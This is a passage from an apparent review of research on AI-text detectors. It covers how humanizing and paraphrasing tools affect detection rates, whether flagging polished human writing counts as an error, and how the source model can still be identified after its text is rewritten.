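Masrour and colleagues, who work for the detector company Pangram Labs, tested detectors on student essays and matching AI essays. They ran the AI essays through the more fluent of the 19 tools they had audited, which included humanizers and paraphrasers such as Grammarly, and pooled the results. With thresholds set to flag 5% of unaltered human essays, GPTZero's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 60.0%, and Binoculars' fell from 94.2% to 28.2%. The rate for a Pangram classifier not trained on humanized text fell from 100% to 95.7%. A second version, trained on the output of such tools, caught 98.3% of the rewritten essays.

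Pangram had a commercial interest in this result, but Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found something similar and declare no financial interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Four language models each wrote a matching set, and the humanizer StealthGPT rewrote all of the roughly 8,000 AI passages. Before rewriting, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero each missed at most 7% of the AI passages in any genre. Afterwards, averaged over all passages, Pangram missed about 1%, Originality.ai about 5% and GPTZero about 56%. (A fourth detector, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, so its detection rates mean little.)

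The gap was widest for 1,000 novel excerpts that Claude Opus 4 had written. After StealthGPT rewrote them, GPTZero missed 77%, while Pangram caught them all and flagged none of the human novels. The rewritten excerpts could therefore still be distinguished from the human ones, despite GPTZero's failure.

Pangram's success is harder to interpret because Jabarian and Imas didn't run any human-written passages through StealthGPT. Pangram may have detected what was left of Claude's writing or, as with Tool B in the earlier example, the rewriting tool's own style. Many humanizers are language models, so a detector trained on ordinary AI text might flag their output even if a person wrote the original.

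In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked frequent users of language models to judge whether 300 articles, some of them paraphrased or humanized, were written by a person or by AI. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about one article and did better than most of the detectors tested. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features that are difficult for software to assess.

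Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result for Pangram in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and used Gemini 3 Flash to produce three AI versions of each: a rewrite of the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article as context, and a new abstract written from the article. They then ran all four versions, including the human original, through the humanizer Undetectable AI. The study therefore has rewritten human controls, which are rare in tests of commercial tools.

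The 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 give the cleanest comparison because they predate ChatGPT. The table shows the share of them that each detector flagged.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, before humanizing | Pangram, after | GPTZero, before humanizing | GPTZero, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini's rewrite of the abstract alone | 64.4% | 3.3% | 37.6% | 3.3% |
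| All three Gemini versions together | 80.6% | 1.5% | 55.8% | 4.0% |

Pangram flagged 1.5% of the AI versions and 0.3% of the human originals after humanizing. By the inequality in the previous section, this difference implies only that the total variation distance is at least about 0.01. The true distance could be much larger, because flag rates contain almost no information about separability when nearly every text in both groups scores below the threshold. The detectors' scores may not be much more informative. The rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores for the abstracts fell from 0.72 before humanizing to 0.10 afterwards. A classifier retrained on humanized abstracts might still distinguish the two groups, but Karr and colleagues did not train one.

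In the middle row of the table, Pangram flagged none of the original human abstracts, 64% after Gemini rewrote them, and 3% after Undetectable AI rewrote Gemini's versions. Gemini's edits went beyond correcting grammar, so the 64% rate doesn't apply to authors who only use a spell-checker. Karr and colleagues argue that authors who openly use AI to polish their own work can face a higher risk of sanctions than people who humanize a text that AI wrote. They thank Pangram for the use of its software, though the results are unfavorable to it.

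GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model also tested as a detector, flagged about 70% of the humanized AI versions from the 2013–15 set, far more than either commercial detector. But it also flagged 47% of the unaltered human abstracts, so much of its apparent robustness may come from a tendency to flag academic prose.

Wang and colleagues audited 363 texts that 11 commercial humanizers produced in October 2026 from 33 AI-written essays, emails, news articles and other pieces. The detector scores come from a public leaderboard. The average probability of human authorship across seven commercial detectors ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. The audit included no human texts of the same genres, so it gives no false positive rate.

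Wang and colleagues tested Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, on the same texts. On average, it gave the AI sources a 0.93 probability of being AI and the humanized versions 0.88. Its average was still 0.86 for the tool whose output the commercial detectors rated 0.96 human. However, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI in a separate test on US government prose, so its high scores may partly reflect a bias toward answering "AI".

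### Why the results disagree

GPTZero appears in five of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Type of tool | Before | After | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues | Paraphraser | 94% | 89% | Texts flagged as at least partly AI |
| Alshammari and Rao | Paraphraser | 100% | 93% | Average AI score, DeepSeek-V3 answers |
| Masrour and colleagues | Both types | 99.7% | 60% | Texts caught at 5% false positives |
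| Jabarian and Imas | Humanizer | 99% | 44% | Texts caught, with thresholds fitted to the data |
| Karr and colleagues | Humanizer | 56% | 4% | Texts caught at a threshold of 0.5, 2013–15 abstracts |

Part of the spread comes from the detectors' thresholds. In the study by Masrour and colleagues, GPTZero caught 60% of the rewritten essays at a 5% false positive rate but only 35% at its default threshold, where it flagged 1.5% of human essays. The detection rate of the Pangram classifier without humanizer training likewise fell from 95.7% to 73.1%. The choice of threshold alone can therefore make a rewriting tool seem to reduce detection slightly or substantially.

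For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated their own human and AI passages. Pangram's threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.002, and GPTZero's for novels rounds to 1.0000. If they used these thresholds for the humanized passages too, a review that Pangram scored 0.01 counted as caught, and a novel excerpt that GPTZero scored 0.99 counted as missed. The fixed threshold of 0.5 that Karr and colleagues used would reverse both results. The choice of threshold can't explain everything, because Pangram's threshold for novels also rounds to 1.0000 and it still missed no humanized excerpts.

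At default thresholds, adding humanized text to Pangram's training data raised its detection rate on rewritten essays from 73.1% to 97.5%, but also raised its false positive rate on ordinary human essays from 0.3% to 3.4%. When Masrour and colleagues held the false positive rate at 5% for both versions, detection rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Much of the gain at default thresholds therefore came from the new version flagging essays more readily.

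Detectors and humanizers also change over time. Jabarian and Imas used Pangram's software from May 2025, while Karr and colleagues used version 3.2 against a humanizer that had reached version 11. A newer detector doesn't necessarily do better if the humanizers have changed too. A single result also reveals little about a tool. In the study of abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 95% of the AI versions that Undetectable AI had rewritten. In the leaderboard data that Wang and colleagues used, seven commercial detectors gave the same service's output an average score of only 0.13 for human authorship. The source texts, detectors and dates all differed. Jabarian and Imas expect such instability and recommend regular, public audits of detectors.

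Detection did not consistently improve with text length. Pangram missed between 2.5% and 5% of the humanized Amazon reviews, which were about 80 words long before rewriting, and none of the novel excerpts, which were about 1,000. But it missed more news articles, at around 450 words, than blog posts, at around 200. GPTZero's worst result was on the novel excerpts. Length also doesn't explain Pangram's failure on the abstracts, which averaged 229 words after humanizing, because it caught at least 98% of humanized blog posts of roughly that length.

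The amount of rewriting also matters. On the DeepThink answers, where the source texts and detectors stayed the same, QuillBot's humanizer weakened all three detectors more than its paraphraser did. But a rewrite that weakens one detector can help another. Wang and colleagues ran a free, open humanizer on 92 passages of US government prose that language models had restated in a deliberately stereotyped AI style. Humanizing lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86, but raised Binoculars' from 0.54 to 0.65 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.57 to 0.69.

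Detection also depends on the type of change. Masrour and colleagues tested detectors on RAID, a public benchmark that includes AI texts that have been paraphrased or had synonyms swapped in. At 5% false positives, Binoculars caught 80% of the paraphrased texts but only 44% of those with swapped synonyms. This fits how Binoculars works, since it looks for predictable wording and an ill-fitting synonym is improbable. The Pangram classifier without humanizer training caught slightly more of the synonym-swapped texts (96%) than of the paraphrased ones (92%).

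### Damage to the text

The tools also changed what the texts said, so some of the lost detection may not come from removing an author's style. In one example that Jabarian and Imas print, StealthGPT rewrote a Claude Sonnet 4 news story about a failed bill on training for state legislators. It added testimony from a named state employee who does not appear in Claude's story. In another example, a remark that many people prefer a certain term became a recommendation supposedly made by a medical council in 2017.

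Masrour and colleagues measured the loss of quality by asking GPT-4o whether the original passage or its rewrite was more fluent. It chose the rewrite 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. Undetectable AI was in the worst group because its rewrites used simple prose and added typing errors. The service may have improved by the time Karr and colleagues used it, but they did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Nearly all of those abstracts evaded detection, but some may have been too flawed for an author to submit.

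The audit by Wang and colleagues gives the best measurements of lost facts. Of the 33 source texts, 20 contained details that their program could check, including 56 numbers and 23 names. Each humanizer changed or dropped between 2 and 13 of the numbers and up to 8 of the names. When a second AI system checked a sample of the program's work, about one in six of the flagged changes turned out not to be real. The program also missed some real changes. For example, one humanizer turned advice to rest for two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, but the program counted the number 2 as preserved because it appeared elsewhere in the text.

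In the audit, tools that altered more facts had only a weak tendency to get more human-looking scores. If such damage were the main reason detectors fail, the tendency should have been stronger. The rank correlation between keeping facts and looking human was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no relationship. The two tools with the least human-looking output still altered details in 55% and 45% of the documents that contained any.

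## Experiments that rewrite both human and AI text

Ordinary benchmarks compare human text with language model text, which differ in both who planned the content and who chose the final words. A detector can do well by responding to either difference, and its score doesn't show which one it used. Having a model rewrite both kinds of text separates the two differences, because a model then chose the final words in both.

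### ARB: four versions of each text

For ARB, Perrone and Romano built the four text groups from 600 BBC news reports, 600 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 600 web pages. Four open-weight models, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, did all the AI writing and rewriting, bringing the total to 23,400 texts. Perrone and Romano told the models to keep the meaning and change the wording when rewriting, and did not mention detectors.

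Perrone and Romano then ran five detectors, always using the human originals to set the threshold. For three of the detectors, the table shows the share of texts each flagged at a 1% false positive rate, with the AUROC against the human originals in brackets. RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphraser.

| Detector | AI original | AI rewritten | Human rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
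| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% (0.990) | 78.3% (0.971) | 30.8% (0.874) |
| Binoculars | 93.5% (0.983) | 83.0% (0.952) | 15.1% (0.666) |
| RADAR | 66.8% (0.913) | 64.6% (0.903) | 12.2% (0.596) |

The other two detectors, both older classifiers, flagged under 3% of every group, so they reveal little about rewriting.

When a model rewrote its own text, detection fell by only 2 to 13 percentage points. The detectors flagged far less of the human text rewritten by the same models, although its wording also came from a model. Machine wording alone is therefore usually not enough to trigger these detectors, which also respond to something carried over from the AI draft.

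The contrast looks smaller when measured by AUROC. With Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC 0.874), rewording moved human prose far toward the machine end of the scale, but usually not past the most machine-like 1% of the human originals. The shift was much smaller with Binoculars.

Perrone and Romano do not report an AUROC for rewritten human text against rewritten AI text, the central comparison of the rewriting test. However, Binoculars' average detection rates for the two rewritten groups were 83.0% and 15.1%, so the total variation distance between the groups is at least 0.68 on average, ignoring sampling error. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier would be right at least 84% of the time. For the originals, the same calculation gives 0.925 and 96%. A good deal of the difference between human and AI text therefore survived rewriting.

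It is harder to say how much of the difference in detection reflects who wrote the draft, because the models changed the human texts more than their own (a normalised edit distance of 0.602 against 0.348). The rewrites of human texts also shared less vocabulary with their sources. Other researchers have built detectors on this tendency of models to edit AI text less. The rewrites of AI texts may have stayed detectable partly because the models left so much of the text unchanged, and heavier editing might have lowered the 83.0%. Lighter editing of the human texts would have left more human wording in place and probably produced even fewer flags. Perrone and Romano recommend a follow-up that changes both kinds of text by the same amount.

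The results may also depend on the rewriters, which were small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. A commercial paraphraser could behave differently. Alsadhan's experiment with QuillBot found a gap in the same direction between the two rewritten groups, but a smaller one (34% against 12%). The type of text matters too, as Binoculars lost less on rewritten human stories than on rewritten news and web pages.

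### Sorting the same texts by content or by wording

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HART, a benchmark that separates content from wording. It has equal numbers of human originals, human texts that a language model polished or reorganised, AI originals, and AI texts that people, commercial tools or a language model made more human-like. Users can choose which of these count as AI text, and the choice changes how well Fast-DetectGPT scores on the same texts. Its AUROC is 0.862 when only the unedited AI originals count, 0.778 when any text with AI involvement counts, and 0.711 when any text whose content came from AI counts.

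Bao, Rong and colleagues then had a language model restate every text in all four groups briefly in plain words, which removes much of the style, and ran Fast-DetectGPT on the restatements. The AUROC for recognising AI content rose from 0.711 to 0.798, while the AUROC for recognising unedited AI originals fell from 0.862 to 0.738. Combining the scores for the original and the restatement raised the AUROC for AI content to 0.855. Restating the texts seems to have removed differences in wording that misled Fast-DetectGPT, although rewriting can never improve on what the best possible classifier could do with the original texts.

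Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, found a score that follows the origin of a draft without restating anything. Their detector, CPD, uses one language model to look up the probability of each word twice: once given all the preceding text, and once given only the token just before it. The full context usually makes the word more probable, and the model can calculate how large a gain to expect at that point. The score for one word is

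δ = log(p/q) − D

where p is the probability with the full context, q is the probability with only the previous token, and D is the expected gain. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.4 with the full context and 0.1 without it. The gain is log 4, or 1.39, and if the expected gain was 1.0, the word adds 0.39 to the total. CPD sums these values over the text and divides by a standard deviation. A high score points to an AI draft.

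On HART, CPD had an AUROC of 0.892 when Tang and colleagues sorted the texts by who wrote the draft, but only 0.655 when they sorted them by final wording. The second figure should be read with care because HART labels humanized AI text as human wording even where software did the humanizing. More tellingly, CPD separated edited human drafts from edited AI drafts with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.613 for the next best detector. The edited texts therefore still contained evidence of who wrote the draft that older scores didn't capture.

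HART's human and AI drafts were edited differently, which weakens it as a rewriting test. Language models polished or reorganised the human drafts, while the AI drafts were humanized, so part of the 0.767 may come from the difference in editing. In another data set, Tang and colleagues found that the more heavily an AI edited human drafts, the harder they were to tell from direct AI output.

Classifiers trained on HART texts can separate the four groups fairly well. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained one that recognised an average of about 83% of the texts in each group at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75% for an ordinary classifier based on RoBERTa. But a trained classifier can learn to tell polishing from humanizing, so these rates don't measure how much of the original author's signal is left. In the main experiment, versions of the same source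 text could appear in both the training and the test data, so Li and colleagues also ran a stricter split to rule that out.

### Human paraphrases and single sentences

Lau and Zubiaga (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection*, assembled a collection that includes paraphrases by people, whereas software did all the rewording in ARB. Each test used 150 human originals, 150 human paraphrases, 150 AI texts and 150 machine paraphrases of the AI texts. The human material came from older data sets of news, Quora questions and tweets. Two early models, GPT-2 XL and OPT-1.3B, generated the AI texts.

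Lau and Zubiaga tested an old OpenAI detector on AI text reworded once by DIPPER, a paraphraser from Krishna and colleagues. When the AI text was compared with human originals, the average AUROC was 0.908 and the detection rate at 1% false positives was 28.5%. When human paraphrases replaced the originals, the AUROC fell slightly to 0.883, but the detection rate rose to 35.8%. The detector therefore scored human paraphrases as only slightly more like AI text than human originals.

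They interpret the higher detection rate as a benefit of including human paraphrases, but both comparisons used the same detector and differed only in the human texts used to set its threshold. With 150 human texts, one or two determine where a 1% threshold falls. In one of the two news data sets, the paraphrases were also short summaries of whole BBC articles, so length changed along with wording. People reworded the human texts and software reworded the AI texts, so the two groups still differ in wording as well as origin, as they do in an ordinary benchmark.

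*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) comes closer to the four-group design. It starts with 16,233 short human texts, mostly single sentences, each with a human-written paraphrase. It adds an AI paraphrase of each text, an AI-written counterpart, and versions of that counterpart after one and three rounds of AI paraphrasing. The table gives the AUROC for two detectors scoring one text at a time.

| Comparison | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
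|---|---|---|
| Human original and AI original | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Human original and AI text paraphrased three times | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Human text paraphrased by AI and AI text paraphrased once | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Human text paraphrased by a person and by AI | 0.65 | 0.57 |

RADAR's results show how misleading a one-sided test can be. Three rounds of paraphrasing had no apparent effect on it in the first two rows, but its AUROC fell to 0.63 once AI had paraphrased the human text too. The score probably held steady in the second row largely because RADAR can detect the paraphrasers' own machine wording, whoever wrote the source. The last row supports this explanation, because RADAR still does better than chance there even though the content on both sides is human.

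Zha and colleagues conclude that detection collapses to an AUROC between 0.526 and 0.748 when the source is human. The upper figure is RADAR's result for the third row when it could compare texts in pairs. The lower figure comes from a different task, which compares AI text paraphrased once with AI text paraphrased three times and involves no human writing.

Fast-DetectGPT could not separate the two paraphrased groups in PADBen, but in ARB it flagged 78% of one and 31% of the other. Text length is the most likely reason for the difference. ARB's rewrites average more than 200 words, while PADBen's are single sentences, which give a likelihood-based detector very little evidence. The rewriting procedures also differ. Zha and colleagues paraphrased PADBen's human sentences with three models and its AI sentences with a separate, repeated procedure, so PADBen doesn't hold the rewriting tool constant.

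Some classifiers still work on reworded text, despite the larger losses on short texts. Perrone and Romano cite work by Mady and colleagues (2026) on HC3 PLUS, a data set that includes ChatGPT answers that have been translated, summarised or paraphrased. Classifiers that were nearly perfect on unmodified text lost 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on human and on AI text) but stayed well above chance.

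### Human text that AI has polished

Many people ask a model only to improve their own draft, not to rewrite it in full. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) studied how detectors treat these polished drafts. They took 300 human texts from six domains and asked five language models to polish each one to 11 degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to altering 75% of the words. They removed versions whose meaning had drifted, which left 14,713. They then scored these with twelve detectors, using the thresholds that best separated unedited human text from AI text.

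Detectors flagged more texts after even the lightest polishing. After extremely minor changes by GPT-4o, they flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts, depending on the detector. The rate for GLTR, an early statistical detector, rose from 7% on the unedited texts to 41%. When Llama 2, an older and smaller model, did the polishing, commercial detectors also flagged many of the texts: ZeroGPT flagged 32%, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

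The detectors flagged an average of 45% of the texts that Llama 2 had lightly polished, compared with 25% to 32% for the other models. Saha and Feizi see this as a bias against older and smaller models, but some of the extra flags may be due to more machine wording in Llama 2's texts. Their filter kept only 62% of the versions Llama 2 made when asked for a given degree of polish, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's, so Llama 2 probably made bigger changes than the instructions called for.

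A flag rate is also a poor measure of how much a model changed a text. RoBERTa-large, another older classifier, flagged 48% of the texts with minor polish and 52% of those with major polish. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when the model was told to alter 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was told to alter 75%. Both detectors were developed to separate human text from AI text, not to place text on a scale between the two.

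Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a model to measure that scale directly. Three of the four researchers work for Pangram. The team had language models edit human texts from before 2022, using 303 different instructions, and measured how much each edited version differed from its source. EditLens learned to predict that difference from the edited text alone. On Saha and Feizi's data, its scores correlated at 0.80 with the number of character changes, compared with 0.62 for Pangram's standard detector at the time and 0.33 for Fast-DetectGPT.

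Thai and colleagues also converted the score into three labels: human, AI-edited and AI-generated. EditLens labeled 90% of the test texts correctly, compared with 75% for GPTZero, which has its own "mixed" category. EditLens had the advantage of training on similar material. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, which were not in its training data, and to 0.85 on text from an unfamiliar model.

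One of their checks applied the same kinds of edits to human and AI originals. A single round of AI editing raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 and lowered that of AI texts by 0.05. If human originals start near 0 and AI originals near 1, the two groups would still be more than half the scale apart after editing. The result shows that EditLens responds to more than the presence of edits, but not that AI editing leaves AI text unchanged, because the AI texts' scores had almost no room to rise. *MixDetect* (2026), which estimates AI editing word by word, reports a related pattern in which its total rises when AI edits a text but stays nearly the same when one person edits another's writing.

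A single writing assistant can cover much of this scale. Thai and colleagues ran 197 human texts through nine of Grammarly's built-in commands. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest EditLens scores, while commands to summarise a text or add detail produced the highest. A writer who says "I only used Grammarly" could therefore mean anything from corrected commas to newly written sentences. AI editors also use some words much more often than people do, which their users may not notice. Shan and colleagues found the word "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

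### Whether flagging rewritten human text is an error

Saha and Feizi count every flag on a polished human text as a false positive, whereas Perrone and Romano count a flag on a rewritten human text as a correct detection. Fast-DetectGPT's rate of 30.8% in ARB is therefore a low detection rate, but it would be a high false positive rate by Saha and Feizi's standard.

The case for calling it an error when a detector flags human writing that AI has lightly polished is that a teacher who sees "AI-generated" will usually conclude that the student didn't do the work. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) raises the same concern for writers who only wanted a more readable draft. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, argue that the content of a lightly edited text belongs to the person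 who wrote it. With heavier rewriting, they say, one could credit the content to the person and the structure to the AI. Li and colleagues note that many policies on academic writing similarly treat polishing as legitimate help that needs no disclosure but prohibit humanizing AI text.

However, a model that rewrites a human text chooses many of the words, and detectors examine words. Desai and colleagues take this view, labeling such texts as AI prose with human ideas. A publisher that promises readers human prose would want to know about a full AI rewrite, whoever had the ideas.

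Saha and Feizi's data can be used to test this defence. If flags correctly identified machine wording, they should become more common as a model changes more of the text, but for Fast-DetectGPT and RoBERTa-large they hardly do. The defence is also weak for the lightest edits. GLTR flagged 27% of the texts in which GPT-4o was told to change 1% of the words, and even if the model changed more than that, most of the words were probably still the writer's own. EditLens more plausibly measures machine wording, because its score rises with the amount of editing, but a high score doesn't show whether a person wrote the first draft.

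Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) point out that data sets define AI-generated text by their own criteria, which are sometimes unstated. They define one such criterion, τ, as the smallest share of AI-written tokens that makes a document count as AI text. Flagging an essay that a model has lightly proofread is correct if τ is close to zero, but a false positive if τ is one half. But τ counts only words, so an essay that a model has completely reworded is AI text under either setting, even if every idea came from the student.

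## Identifying the source model after its text is rewritten

A rewriting test can leave out human writing. Experimenters give several language models the same prompts, have one program reword all the answers, and train a classifier to name the model that wrote each original, a task called source attribution. Recognising the program's style, as RADAR could on PADBen, doesn't help the classifier choose between Claude and Gemini, because the program reworded both models' answers. By the data-processing inequality, anything that still separates the reworded answers must come from the originals, even if the program edits some models' answers more lightly than others.

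Attribution is also a sensitive test because all the texts are fluent, machine-written answers to the same questions. A classifier has to rely on much finer differences than those between, say, a student's essay and ChatGPT's.

Accuracies are hard to compare when the number of models differs, since guessing is right 20% of the time with five models and 12.5% with eight. They can be converted into a minimum for the total variation distance (TV), as with a detector's results. For any two models, A and B, the share of A's texts that the classifier labels "A" takes the place of the detection rate, and the share of B's texts that it labels "A" takes the place of the false positive rate. With equal numbers of texts from each model, averaging over all pairs gives

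average TV ≥ (N × a − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of models and a is the accuracy. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

### Paraphrase, translation and summary

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time.

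They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each version. They did the same with four base models, which have not had the training that turns a language model into an assistant. These models continued passages of web text instead of answering questions. The table gives the accuracy, with the minimum average TV in brackets.

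| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% (0.97) | 87.3% (0.83) |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% (0.89) | 71.7% (0.62) |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% (0.90) | 74.0% (0.65) |
| Summarised | 58.1% (0.48) | 44.7% (0.26) |

(Sun and colleagues give 97.8% for the original chat answers in their rewriting results and 97.1% elsewhere. The gap is too small to matter here.)

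Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning helps identify a model more than exact word choice does. But another of their experiments shows that the words alone are often enough. Removing punctuation and formatting from the chat models' answers lowered accuracy only to 95.1%. They then shuffled the words, which destroys grammar, the order of the argument and the layout, and leaves only which words occur and how often. A classifier trained on the shuffled answers was still right 88.9% of the time. When they shuffled the letters instead, which destroys the words too, accuracy fell to 39.1%.

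Vocabulary is therefore enough to identify most answers. Some of the differences are habits of wording. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often began with "according to the text" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models. A paraphraser can easily replace "certainly", but it has to keep most of the words about the answer's topic. Much of the vocabulary probably survived paraphrasing, so the 91.4% result afterwards doesn't show that a classifier can do without it.

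Formatting is a bigger problem for their conclusion. Sun and colleagues print one of GPT-4o's answers, a list of eleven ways to cope with loneliness, next to its paraphrase. The paraphrase keeps all eleven items in the same order, with their numbers and bold headings. When they replaced all the text with a placeholder and left only the headings, lists and bold type, their classifier still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time.

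The base models, which mostly write plain text, give a rough idea of how much formatting matters. Their formatting alone identified the source model with only 38.5% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points for the base models and six for the chat models. The base models' original texts were also harder to tell apart than the chat models', so formatting may not explain the whole difference.

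Accuracy was about the same after translation into Chinese as after paraphrasing, even though translation seems like a more drastic change. A careful translator replaces each English phrase with a Chinese counterpart, so if a model overuses "certainly" in English, its translated text will overuse the Chinese equivalent. Such a translation is close to the reversible code described earlier, which leaves TV unchanged. The one-paragraph summaries removed most of the detail as well as the lists and headings, so the fall in accuracy to 58.1% has at least two possible causes.

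### What each group of features loses

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrasing and the removal of surface cues separately and then together. For 799 prompts, they collected answers from eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer in full. To remove surface cues, they trimmed the beginning and end of each answer, where stock openings and closings tend to be, and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

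They used logistic regression on four groups of features. The behavioural group covers length, layout, punctuation and repetition. The stylometric group covers vocabulary variety and grammatical patterns, and the lexical group counts words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The semantic group is a vector from a commercial embedding model, which is meant to represent what a text is about. The table shows how often the regression identified the right model using each group. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

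| Features | Original | Paraphrased | Surface cues removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 52.4% | 48.1% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Stylometric | 60.7% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 41.8% |
| Lexical | 80.1% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Semantic | 66.0% | 57.8% | 50.9% | 41.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.9% |

Modarres and colleagues recomputed the features for every version of the text and fitted their preprocessing to the training portion of each. This implies that they trained and tested each classifier on text that had received the same treatment, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiment. If so, the figures are for retrained classifiers, and the minimum average TV between models falls from 0.79 for the originals to 0.68 after paraphrasing and 0.50 after both treatments.

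With all the features combined, removing surface cues lowered the classifier's accuracy more than paraphrasing every sentence did. Paraphrasing hardly affected the behavioural features because Modarres and colleagues had told GPT-4o mini to keep the list structure and roughly the same length, which preserved most of what those features measure. Only the last column gives results with both the original wording and the layout removed, and there the classifier was still right more than four times as often as guessing.

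The lexical features lost the most accuracy to paraphrasing, 12 points, but remained the best single group. GPT-4o mini was told to keep every name, number and example, so the paraphrases share many words with the originals. As Modarres and colleagues acknowledge, the semantic features also reflect style and layout, so their accuracy after paraphrasing can't be credited to meaning alone. Removing only surface cues, which barely changes what a text means, lowered their accuracy by 15 points.

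Accuracy also depended on how much text the classifier had. After both treatments, it identified the model 27% of the time from the last 50 words of an answer and 22% from the first 50.

Closely related models were much harder to tell apart. A classifier choosing between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 was right 62% of the time on the originals and 55% after both treatments. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy fell from 66% to 56%. The signal that survives rewriting seems to be mainly one that models in the same family share.

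### Where fingerprints come from

Training data is the obvious explanation for differences between model families. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) tested how much of those differences it explains. The study began with six public base models of about the same size, trained by different organisations on different data. A classifier given the whole text identified the source model 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

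The researchers then trained their own models on the same data. The classifier was right 55.6% of the time for three models of different sizes, against 33.3% for guessing. It was right 46.1% of the time for three models of the same size that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. On the TV scale, the minimum fell from 0.82 for the public models to 0.33 for the different sizes and 0.19 for the different seeds. Most of a model's fingerprint therefore seems to come from its training data, but chance events in training also contribute.

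Chance events mainly affected how often the models used particular words. For the models with different seeds, a classifier that only counted pieces of words was right 44.5% of the time, almost as often as the one that used the whole text. For the models of different sizes, counting was right only 39.0% of the time, so size also changed something beyond word frequencies. The differences caused by the starting weights and by the data order both faded as training continued. Suzuki and colleagues did not rewrite any of the texts. But paraphrasing would disturb small differences in word frequency, which may be why the two sizes of Llama 3.1 differed so little after rewriting.

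Training a base model to be an assistant can overwrite its existing fingerprint. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

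A fingerprint can therefore point to the model that supplied the training text instead of the one that wrote the answer. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, a method that trains one model to imitate each model family and attributes a text to the family whose imitation predicts it best. ATLAS correctly matched all six models that developers had trained on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini to the family that supplied the output. It also attributed 85% of the texts from Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, though Kimi's developer reports no such training. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked frontier models to name the lab behind a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the eight other labs, the best models were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3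 for Claude's.

Fingerprints also change when a developer updates a model. Ko and colleagues retested Sun and colleagues' classifier design on five model families. Its accuracy was 99.6% on the kinds of text and model versions it had trained on and 95.0% on new kinds of text, but only 72.0% on new versions of the same models. When both the kind of text and the version were new, accuracy was 65.3%. A high score after paraphrasing therefore applies to the particular versions the classifier trained on, and a classifier from last year might do much worse on this year's models even if the text hasn't been paraphrased.

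### Whether style or content carries the signal

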